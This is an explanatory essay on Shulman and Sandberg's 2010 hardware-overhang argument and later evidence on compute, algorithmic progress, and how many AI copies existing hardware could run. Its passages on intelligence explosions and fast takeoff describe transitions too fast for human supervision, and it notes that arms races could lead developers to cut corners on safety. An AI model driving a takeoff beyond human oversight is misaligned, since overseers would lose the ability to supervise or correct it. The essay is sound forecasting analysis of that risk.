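# Shulman and Sandberg's "Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity" (2010) and the hardware overhang argument

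## The 2010 argument: why late AI would arrive suddenly

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) is a short conference paper by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg about how sudden the arrival of powerful artificial intelligence would be. Shulman and Sandberg argued that when human-level AI arrives, and how fast events move afterward, both depend on what holds AI research back. If researchers lack computing power, AI would come early and its effects would build up gradually at first. If they lack ideas, AI would come late, when the world has far more computing power than one AI needs, and its effects would come almost at once.

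Shulman was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sandberg was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They gave the talk in Munich on 6 October 2010, at ECAP10, the eighth European Conference on Computing and Philosophy. The next day, Sandberg (2010) explained the reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*. The paper's abstract states the view that Shulman and Sandberg set out to examine, and the blog post gives their reply.

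"Singularity" in the title means an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965.

### The hardware argument

The abstract attributes the following argument to several well-known writers on AI:

1. Computer hardware will keep improving exponentially, and within several decades processing power beyond that of the human brain will be inexpensive.
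2. Once such power is inexpensive, researchers will probably develop the software for broadly human-level AI, and then superhuman AI, within two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

Sandberg's blog version has somewhat different numbers. In this version, Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, delivers cheap human-level processors by about 2040. Human-level AI follows within 30 years and leads to an intelligence explosion by 2070. The extra decade comes from allowing more time to write the software, and it doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

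Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did the most to quantify the argument. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started with the retina, because robot vision programs do a similar job. Such a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement. The retina makes about a million of these detections ten times a second, so a computer needs roughly 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match it. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 million MIPS. Moravec extrapolated the price of computing and expected home computers to reach that figure before 2030. He used past examples to argue that software would follow hardware. For example, programs that could read most printed text appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces appeared once they passed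 100 MIPS.

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, gave software a larger role. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost ten million dollars at the time and that the price would halve about every four years. But he thought the critical bottleneck was finding a general theory of problem solving, which might take anywhere from one to fifty years.

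In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast largely on the hardware trend. He also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Shulman and Sandberg later analysed a very similar situation.

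### If the critics are right

Sandberg found the forecast of cheap hardware "pretty plausible". He thought the step from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion was moderately plausible, because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and evolution did not shape humans to be good at AI research. He listed the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers among the critics of the hardware argument. Such critics usually attack the link between hardware and software, since people can have a powerful computer without knowing how to program it.

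This dispute dates from the start of Moravec's career. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, considered the computers of the early 1970s sufficient for human-level AI. McCarthy joked that the field lacked "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In an exchange of letters published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec why, if the speed of the typical researcher's computer drives progress, one shouldn't fire most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

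If the critics are right, human-level AI is further off than Moravec thought. Shulman and Sandberg took that as given and asked what else follows. Hardware keeps improving while the ideas are missing. Computers that could each run a human-level AI become affordable, then cheap, and people buy many of them for other purposes. When somebody eventually finds the missing ideas, all the surplus hardware is immediately available for AI.

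Owners of the new system could use the surplus in three ways. They could run more copies, because software costs almost nothing to duplicate. In *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), an early work to cite the 2010 paper, Salamon and Bostrom noted that legal buying of computing power would stop when one more AI would earn less than its computing costs. Owners could also run the same system faster, since a program, unlike a brain, speeds up on faster hardware. Or they could build a larger, more intelligent version. Sandberg treated these uses as equivalent. He assumed that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware it gets, and that more effective intelligence means a bigger and faster intelligence explosion.

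As a hypothetical example, suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, and the software arrives 20 years after running one copy became affordable. Computing power per dollar would have doubled ten times by then, so a budget that once covered one copy would cover 2^10, or 1,024. In general, a delay of *t* years with a doubling time of *d* years multiplies the number of copies by 2^(*t*/*d*), so the surplus grows exponentially with the delay.

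### If hardware is the bottleneck

If the hardware argument is sound and the software is ready as soon as somebody can afford to run it, the first human-level AI will cost nearly as much to run as its makers can pay. Sandberg pictured it running on a future counterpart of Sequoia, a supercomputer planned at the time, or of Google's servers. Such a project has little computing power left for more copies. With the same two-year doubling as above and a constant budget, its makers could run two copies after two years, but would need 20 years to reach the thousand that the software-limited project has on its first day.

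They would probably not wait that long, because the AI could help to design better hardware. Sandberg's claim was only that growth in this case starts at the pace of Moore's law or whatever succeeds it. Solomonoff's essay contains a simple model of what might come next. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

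d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

In the left-hand equation, the community grows at a rate set by *R*, the yearly spending on AI computers, times the computing power each dollar buys. In the right-hand equation, hardware improves at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose *A* so that computing power per dollar doubles every four years as long as *c* stays at 1. When *c* reaches 2, the doubling takes two years. Faster hardware improvement in turn makes the community grow faster, and *c* becomes infinite at a finite date. If a year's spending buys a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, that date is about 11 years away. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold was likely within those 11 years.

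The "softer" singularity of Sandberg's title can still end in an explosion, but society first gets some years in which AI systems are few and expensive and people can watch them improve.

### Late and smooth

Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect early AI and an explosion that begins at the speed of hardware progress, while pessimists should expect late AI and a very sharp explosion. This makes it hard to defend the view that AI is far away and that there will also be plenty of time to adjust when it comes.

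The two cases are the ends of a scale, and the length of the delay determines where the outcome falls between them. Even under the hardware argument, the software could take 20 or 30 years to arrive after human-level processing becomes cheap. If computing power doubled every two years, a project that took that long could run between 1,000 and about 33,000 copies. Moravec's version also produces a surplus for another reason. He doubted that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one human, and expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. At that price, the cost of the supercomputer would buy 20,000 brains. A gradual start therefore requires developers to spend nearly all they can on the first system, as Sandberg expected but Moravec did not.

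Someone who expects a late and smooth transition can also deny one of the assumptions. Hardware might stop improving soon after it matches the brain, so that even a long wait for the software would build up little surplus. Or the software might improve in many small steps, with every generation of AI already using as much hardware as it profitably can. A participant in a 2014 online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argued for the second possibility in the session *Superintelligence 6*. If hardware is cheap and helpful, and can partly make up for poor software, it would be surprising for a project to reach human level without already using a lot of it. Another participant replied that the right algorithm might be so unlike brute-force methods that it does not work at all until it suddenly does, but admitted that one would then have to explain the sudden jump, which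 the spare hardware does not do.

The weakest point in the 2010 argument is probably its reliance on the missing software arriving more or less all at once. The reasoning works well in that case, but much less well if useful but sub-human systems come first and compete for the same computers.

Shulman and Sandberg made a conditional claim. The years 2060 and 2070 come from the argument they were examining, not from a forecast of their own. Sandberg's post leans towards the view that software is the bottleneck, but still states the claim conditionally. The date of AI's arrival alone would not refute them, but it would count against their claim if AI arrived late and there was no spare hardware to run it on, or if it arrived early and there was a great deal.

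### The term "hardware overhang"

Sandberg called the surplus a "hardware overhang". The standard definition is now close to the one in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page by a group that studies AI forecasting: enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software for them. Soon after the first such system, there are then probably a great many. In the opposite case the first system is very expensive, and systems like it stay rare for a while. (Some later writers use "overhang" for the room to make training runs larger, which is a separate idea.)

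Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, used the phrase "hardware overhang" in 2008, during a debate with Hanson about how fast AI would improve itself. He was thinking of the hardware's speed as well as its quantity. Processors then ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, so he expected that a correct theory of AI could make high-grade thinking run much faster. Shulman wrote guest posts on brain emulation for the same debate, which appear in the collected volume by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. The 2010 paper added a connection between the overhang and the date of AI's arrival, which made pessimism about software a reason to expect a sharper transition.

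Other writers soon took up the idea. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in 2012. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom used the term for a case in which Moore's law continues while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult". Copies of the first human-level AI would then spread across the existing hardware and soon outnumber people, and they might think thousands or millions of times faster.

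Bostrom had made a version of the hardware argument earlier, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he gave a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, starting from estimates of the brain's processing power. In *Superintelligence*, he used a general formula to explain the effect of spare hardware. In this formula, the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. Hardware can make that resistance low, because a project might grow by several orders of magnitude just by buying more machines.

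### The evidence in 2010

Much of the Munich talk dealt with whether better hardware had improved AI performance. Sandberg summarized the link as weak but real in many fields. Faster machines had brought impressive gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had made it possible to evolve new algorithms and use larger datasets. Cheap computing had also drawn more clever people into computer science, so hardware contributed indirectly to software. Still, better software often seemed to improve performance more than better hardware.

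Sandberg wrote that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved on anything like that scale.

Moravec had already answered this kind of evidence in his 1998 paper. He pointed out that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding fell, the number of research groups grew, and researchers used the gains to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Chess was the exception, because computer companies lent their best hardware to it for the prestige. Chess programs went from playing atrociously to beating the world champion in about forty years, with the help of what Moravec called a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could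 explore.

If Moravec was right, much of the billionfold gain in hardware never reached AI research, so the gain's failure to produce intelligence is weak evidence about the value of hardware. His estimate of the brain's computing power also implied that cheap human-level machines would arrive in the 2020s, so he had no reason to expect human-level AI by 2010. The record up to 2010 fits a shortage of hardware nearly as well as a shortage of ideas.

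Sandberg attributed the slow progress to serial bottlenecks in AI research, meaning steps that have to happen one after another. Important algorithmic inventions are rare and need insight or effort that does not scale with the number of people, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 working for ten. Experiments take time to design and run, and researchers cannot move on until they have the results. If this is the real constraint, progress should be slow, intermittent and possibly unpredictable.

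This explanation is in some tension with the sharp explosion that is supposed to follow. If ten times as many human researchers add little, it is not obvious why a thousand copies of an artificial one would add much. Running the AI faster helps more with a serial bottleneck, because it shortens each step of thinking and each experiment done entirely on a computer, but it does not speed up experiments that have to wait on the physical world. According to the notes for the reading group's session on *Superintelligence 6*, the writer Kevin Kelly objected to fast-takeoff arguments on similar grounds, saying that slower processes soon limit faster thought. Solomonoff, by contrast, suspected that a machine with many times the capacity of one person would produce far more than the same multiple of scientific work, because its parts could share ideas much more completely than human colleagues can.

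### What to do about a late breakthrough

Sandberg considered the sharp and unpredictable case the dangerous one. In it, the right insights come together after decades of disappointment, and an explosion follows almost immediately. Most societies are unprepared, and developers have little time to make the systems docile. The great advantage of getting there first also gives them a reason to cut corners on safety. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) had already raised the problem of time, describing a transition too fast for humans to deliberate at length or supervise it. Shulman and Armstrong returned to the problem the year after the Munich talk. They wrote that more computing power lets AIs work at superhuman speed or in very large numbers. Either would speed up progress but make detailed human supervision infeasible, and states in an arms race might accept that trade.

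In the post, Sandberg first recommended checking the analysis further. He also thought that if AI seems stuck but still makes an occasional significant advance, it might be important to have institutions in place for a late, unexpected breakthrough. He mentioned researchers who recognise the risk, incentives to limit arms races and the spread of the technology, and "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law". He was not hopeful about any of these. Most groups would by definition not see the breakthrough coming, and few people have a reason to pay for protection against something that looks unlikely. He also doubted that anyone would want to slow Moore's law.

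The alternative is to bring the transition forward, to a time when there is less spare hardware. One way would be to remove the software limits on AI now, but Sandberg reasoned that somebody would already have done this if it were easy. He saw more promise in whole brain emulation, scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a program. Emulation needs less theoretical insight into intelligence but a lot of computing power, so it might arrive while hardware is still the constraint. Researchers could speed it up by working on scanning and neuroscience. He also thought emulations would be easier to keep friendly than other AI.

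The plan can fail if neuroscience turns out to be the hard part. Hardware would then advance faster than the neuroscience, and there would be an overhang when the first emulation arrived, as with late AI. Emulation research might also produce the insights that AI research was missing. Sandberg considered this a relatively good outcome, because AI would then arrive early, while computing power was still scarce.

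## Was AI limited by software or by hardware? The record since 2010

In 2010 Sandberg leaned towards software as the bottleneck, because a billionfold gain in hardware had produced so little machine intelligence. Two years later, researchers began to put rapidly growing amounts of computing power into single AI systems, and progress sped up. To tell whether software or hardware was the bottleneck, we need to know how much of that progress came from the extra computing power and how much from better methods.

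### The growth of training runs

Most leading AI systems since 2012 have been neural networks. Developers train a network by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. A training run's compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, that it performs.

AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew the field to this approach in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. Its makers trained it on two gaming graphics cards in about a week. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 (2025) as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet. Training runs grew by that factor in thirteen years, compared with forty years for Sandberg's billionfold gain in hardware.

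The compute of the largest models grew fairly steadily. Epoch AI found that it increased 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, though more slowly after about 2018. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year for leading language models since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all.

Most of this growth came from spending. The cost of training grew 3.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.4 for cheaper computation. Training runs also became longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year according to Epoch AI. A longer run costs more because it uses the chips for longer, so it accounts for part of the 3.5. The remaining factor of 2.5 is spending on larger clusters of chips. On a logarithmic scale, larger clusters account for about 57% of the growth, longer runs for 21% and cheaper computation for 22%. Counting chips instead of dollars, Epoch AI found that since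 2018 the number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold.

The 2010 hardware argument relied only on computation getting steadily cheaper under Moore's law, and left out the possibility that developers would multiply their budgets many times over. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the performance a dollar buys has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. At that rate, with a fixed budget and runs of fixed length, the largest training run would have grown about 37-fold between 2012 and 2025.

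Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put capital spending by big technology companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and gave an expected total of over $1 trillion for 2027. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023.

Budgets could grow like this only because they started so low. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that there was a "compute overhang" between 2010 and 2018. Experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so developers could scale them up quickly once they saw that scaling worked. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed. This was a training overhang, not the hardware overhang that the 2010 paper describes. Moravec had described a similar gap between experiments and available hardware in his 1998 paper.

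That early period could be called a shortage of either hardware or software, because the machines existed but few people knew that larger networks would be worth the cost. Since then hardware has looked more like the constraint. Training compute grows fivefold a year, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold, and the leaders of most major AI companies have said they want more chips than they can get. Epoch AI expects the top developers' growth to depend more directly on total chip production once they hold a larger share of the world's compute.

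### How much came from better methods

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old method's performance. If the old method needs compute *C* and the new one needs *C*/*f*, then *f* is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. For example, a gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute.

Katja Grace made an early comparison of this kind in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She collected performance records for logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning, and estimated how much of each improvement faster hardware could explain. In many of these areas, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as faster hardware. Chess programs, for instance, had gained about 50 rating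 points a year for four decades, roughly half of them from hardware. Some of her data came from problems chosen because progress on them was fast, so her estimates of the software share may be too high.

Michael Hippke tested chess more directly in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). He estimated that the modern program Stockfish, running on an ordinary 486 computer from 1994, would have matched Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hippke concluded that better algorithms were equivalent to about 100 times more compute. Chess therefore had a hardware overhang in the 2010 sense, since people already had computers that could beat the champion and lacked only the program. Chess programs based on neural networks did less well on slow hardware.

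The standard estimate of software progress in language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a similar halving time of nine months for image classification. At these rates, software improved much faster than Moore's law but more slowly than training compute grew. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the decade's improvement in language models to scale.

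Later work makes both the rate and its meaning less certain. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an MIT researcher, objected that they do not and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Yet one of the study's authors now guesses, in an Epoch AI newsletter, that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. That guess includes the later stages of training, for which there is little public data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a range of two- to sixfold a year.

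In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then estimated the separate effects of training compute, progress shared across the field, and each developer's own methods. Shared progress was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. But the compute used to train the best model in their data grew about 5,000-fold, and compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

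The 5,000-fold figure exaggerates the growth because it starts from Meta's Llama 2 70B. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which took more than twenty times as much compute. Measured from GPT-4, compute still grew about 200-fold, which keeps it well ahead of the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods. The balance was different away from the frontier, where major developers cut the compute needed to reach a modest score 50-fold over the same period.

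Some of the software progress may not be algorithmic. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of it comes from better training data. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about $43,000, and by 2026 a small open project called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. As a rough guess, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay from February 2026, attributes a factor of 6 in this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips and 8 to better data.

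### Methods that need scale

The most important revision to the explanation of the measured gains comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), in which the gain from a method depends on the compute used, so the same method can help little in a small run and a lot in a large one. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and all those tested reduced it by less than a factor of 10 together. The 2024 study implied a total reduction by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

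To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes text one step at a time. The transformer, introduced in 2017, processes many steps in parallel and underlies today's language models. Its advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolated to the compute of a notable model in 2023, the move from the LSTM to an early transformer was worth a factor of 352. A correction in 2022 to how developers divide compute between bigger networks and more data was worth another 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, and the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

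If this is right, much of what looked like a stream of new ideas was a couple of ideas that became more valuable as people spent more. Gundlach and colleagues show that a measured rate of progress can then be misleading, because it depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train the same kind of transformer with more compute every year. Their algorithmic efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a standard transformer.

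The evidence is thin, however. The networks had at most 29 million weights, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude in compute. The study also did not test the effect of data or of the reinforcement learning used to train recent "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which seems easier to explain by better data than by scale.

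Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion with a reduced version of GPT-2. He and his colleagues divided improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. Three improvements that help at any scale, including layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a stable range, gave a combined gain in training efficiency of about 3.5-fold even in the small model. The transformer needs scale, and its gain is 10- to 50-fold in large models. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer uses, also needs scale but barely changes the compute needed for training. It seemed of little use in 2019, when models were small, and became valuable once they were large enough for memory to run short.

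Limited hardware can also hinder discovery, because a laboratory may try a good idea at small scale and see no benefit. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though fewer groups could afford runs at the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of top-end chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how much ideas can reduce the need for hardware. The final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 31 million on more powerful chips. But most of V3's best innovations work only at scale.

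Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the dependence on compute into a model. They measured capability by the "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* training compute, *E* the compute spent on experiments and *A* the efficiency of the algorithms. Then

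*Y* = *F*(*AC*)  and  d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ.

In the first equation, capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In the second, λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *E* grows exponentially, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that of *E*. Training and experimental compute have grown together, so the growth rates of both *A* and *C* are then proportional to the growth rate of compute. If *F* is a power law, as the steady trends imply, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

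The model treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms. That assumption makes research hardware-limited from the start and rules out an explosion driven by software alone, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They checked the first equation on two families of models and found that a single power law fitted fairly well, but this is not evidence about whether researchers or experiments limit the search for ideas. If human researchers were added as a second input and staff numbers kept rising as before, halving compute growth would cut growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation does not cover what happens if AI systems take over the research.

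### Running a mind and training one

The hardware argument, however, was about computers as powerful as the brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared several ways of estimating that power. One multiplies the number of synapses by how often signals cross them and by the operations needed to imitate each crossing, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Others start from the retina, as Moravec did, or from the brain's energy use. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

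In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to sustain 10^15 FLOP per second. It cost over $100 million. By 2022, a single Nvidia H100 chip could reach that speed for about $30,000. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B300 chip at 1.35 × 10^16 operations per second in very low-precision arithmetic. More precise arithmetic is slower, but the chip would pass 10^15 even at a tenth of that speed. Price data from Epoch AI imply that the B300 costs roughly $40,000.

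By this measure, the hardware to run one human-level mind existed before Shulman and Sandberg gave their talk, and a small company could afford it by 2022. The software took longer. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models, including the strongest available, on its own staff's work, and that none met its standard for an employee. This favours the software-limited reading. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that estimates of the brain's compute differ by orders of magnitude and that nobody has demonstrated the step from brain-equivalent compute to general intelligence. At Carlsmith's upper estimate, one mind would need tens of thousands of B300s.

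Training evidence, by contrast, favours the hardware-limited reading, because hardware was scarce for the learning methods people had. A computer with 10^15 FLOP per second would take about 16,000 years to complete Grok 4's training run. To finish in three months, a developer needs a machine some 60,000 times as fast. Nobody built machines like that for AI until the 2020s, and developers also need hardware for experiments before the final run.

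Better methods might have made compute less scarce. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so if a person's brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of thirty. GPT-4's training took about twenty times as much in 2023. If researchers had known how to make a machine learn as efficiently as a child, the compute of the early 2020s would have been plenty.

The 2010 argument that either software or hardware would limit AI did not separate the computation needed to produce an AI from the computation needed to run it, because it treated software as something people think up and write down. On that view, a project needs insight to find the program and powerful hardware to run a mind. Sandberg knew that faster machines help researchers find algorithms, but he did not count that computation as part of what the first AI would require. In a neural network, much of the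 software consists of the weights, and producing them takes far more computation than running the network for a day or a year.

AI can arrive early without hardware being scarce. Suppose human-level AI arrives as soon as somebody can afford to train it. The computer that trained it is far faster than a single copy requires, so there is a hardware overhang from the first day, even though hardware determined when the AI arrived. In the terms of 2010, this is the hardware-limited case, in which the developer was expected to be barely able to run one copy.

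### Shulman's later view

Shulman came to describe compute as the main driver of AI progress. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he attributed recent progress to growing budgets, cheaper hardware and better software, with budgets growing much faster than Moore's law. Because spending cannot outgrow the economy for long, he thought human-level AI was more likely to arrive in the years when compute is still growing fast than in an equal number of years afterwards. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he focused more on what happens once the software exists. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, so an equally efficient computer would use a fraction of a cent's worth of electricity an hour.

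This view is closer to Moravec's than to the one in Sandberg's 2010 post, because it implies that the supply of compute helps predict when AI will arrive. It is consistent with the 2010 paper's conditional claim, but it changes the circumstances in which AI might arrive late and suddenly. If budgets stop growing before anyone has trained a human-level system, the data centres will still be there, and a system built on a missing idea found ten years later could use all of them.

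## What a new AI system could do at once with existing computers

Shulman and Sandberg expected a late AI to cause a jump because its owners could run many copies of it on existing computers, and those copies would greatly speed up AI research. Simple arithmetic about neural networks gives a rough number of copies, but their effect on research is much harder to estimate, and researchers still disagree about it.

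### How many copies

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model multiplies every weight it uses by a number and adds up the results, so a model with *N* active weights performs about 2*N* operations per token. Training takes about three times as many, because the computer must also calculate how to adjust each weight, so a training run on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations. Since 6*ND* divided by 2*N* is 3*D*, the same hardware can produce about 3*D* tokens in the time training took, whatever the model's size.

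Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active weights on 20 trillion tokens in 90 days. The same hardware could then produce 60 trillion tokens every 90 days, or about 7.7 million a second, enough to run about 770,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. That is close to the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second.

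The real number would probably be lower, because chips usually run less efficiently when a model writes than when it trains. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed that chips reach only 5 to 30% of their peak speed when a model writes. If the same chips reached 40% in training, the estimate falls from 770,000 copies to between about 100,000 and 580,000.

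Long reasoning reduces the number further. On software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. Epoch AI estimates that a person's thinking in an hour is equivalent to about 30,000 tokens. At GPT-5's rate and full efficiency, the hardware in the example could do the daily work of about 80,000 to 830,000 people. In the worst case for both efficiency and reasoning length, it could do the work of about 10,000 people, roughly as many as all the leading AI companies employ in total.

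Estimates for real companies are higher, since a company owns more hardware than one training run uses. Epoch AI calculated in late 2025 that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, assuming that an AI as good as an expert researcher will cost no more to run than today's models. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, an approach like Moravec's, gives only about 100,000.

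Most of these workers would already be serving paying customers, because Epoch AI's figure covers the 44% of OpenAI's compute that runs finished models. Moving that compute to research would cost OpenAI the revenue that pays for its chips. The company could rent more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

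Even with these deductions, a project that is limited by hardware until the end finishes with enough computing power to run thousands of copies, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Sandberg expected hardly any in *Why early singularities are softer*. The surplus is therefore no longer small if AI arrives early, though it is still larger if AI arrives late. If the performance a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, a ten-year delay multiplies it by 16, and the budget that ran 770,000 copies runs 12 million.

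Sandberg's expectation could still come true if the first AI to match a good researcher needs an enormous amount of compute for every problem. Suppose it always took 10,000 copies working together to equal one first-rate researcher. At 10 tokens a second per copy, the hardware in the example would then run the equivalent of only 77 such researchers.

### Returns to research

Having many copies of an AI system matters most if the copies can improve AI itself. Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would then improve the software again. If each round of improvement came faster than the last, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

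Most models of this process use an equation like the one Whitfill and colleagues used for experiments, with research labour *L* in place of experimental compute:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *L*^λ.

As before, *A* measures the quality of the software and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, but λ now describes how much adding researchers helps. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. An explosion therefore requires λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, or *r*, to be above 1.

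Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three include values below 1. Chan and colleagues used the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, nine would take about 17 months, and software would then improve more than ten times as fast as at the start.

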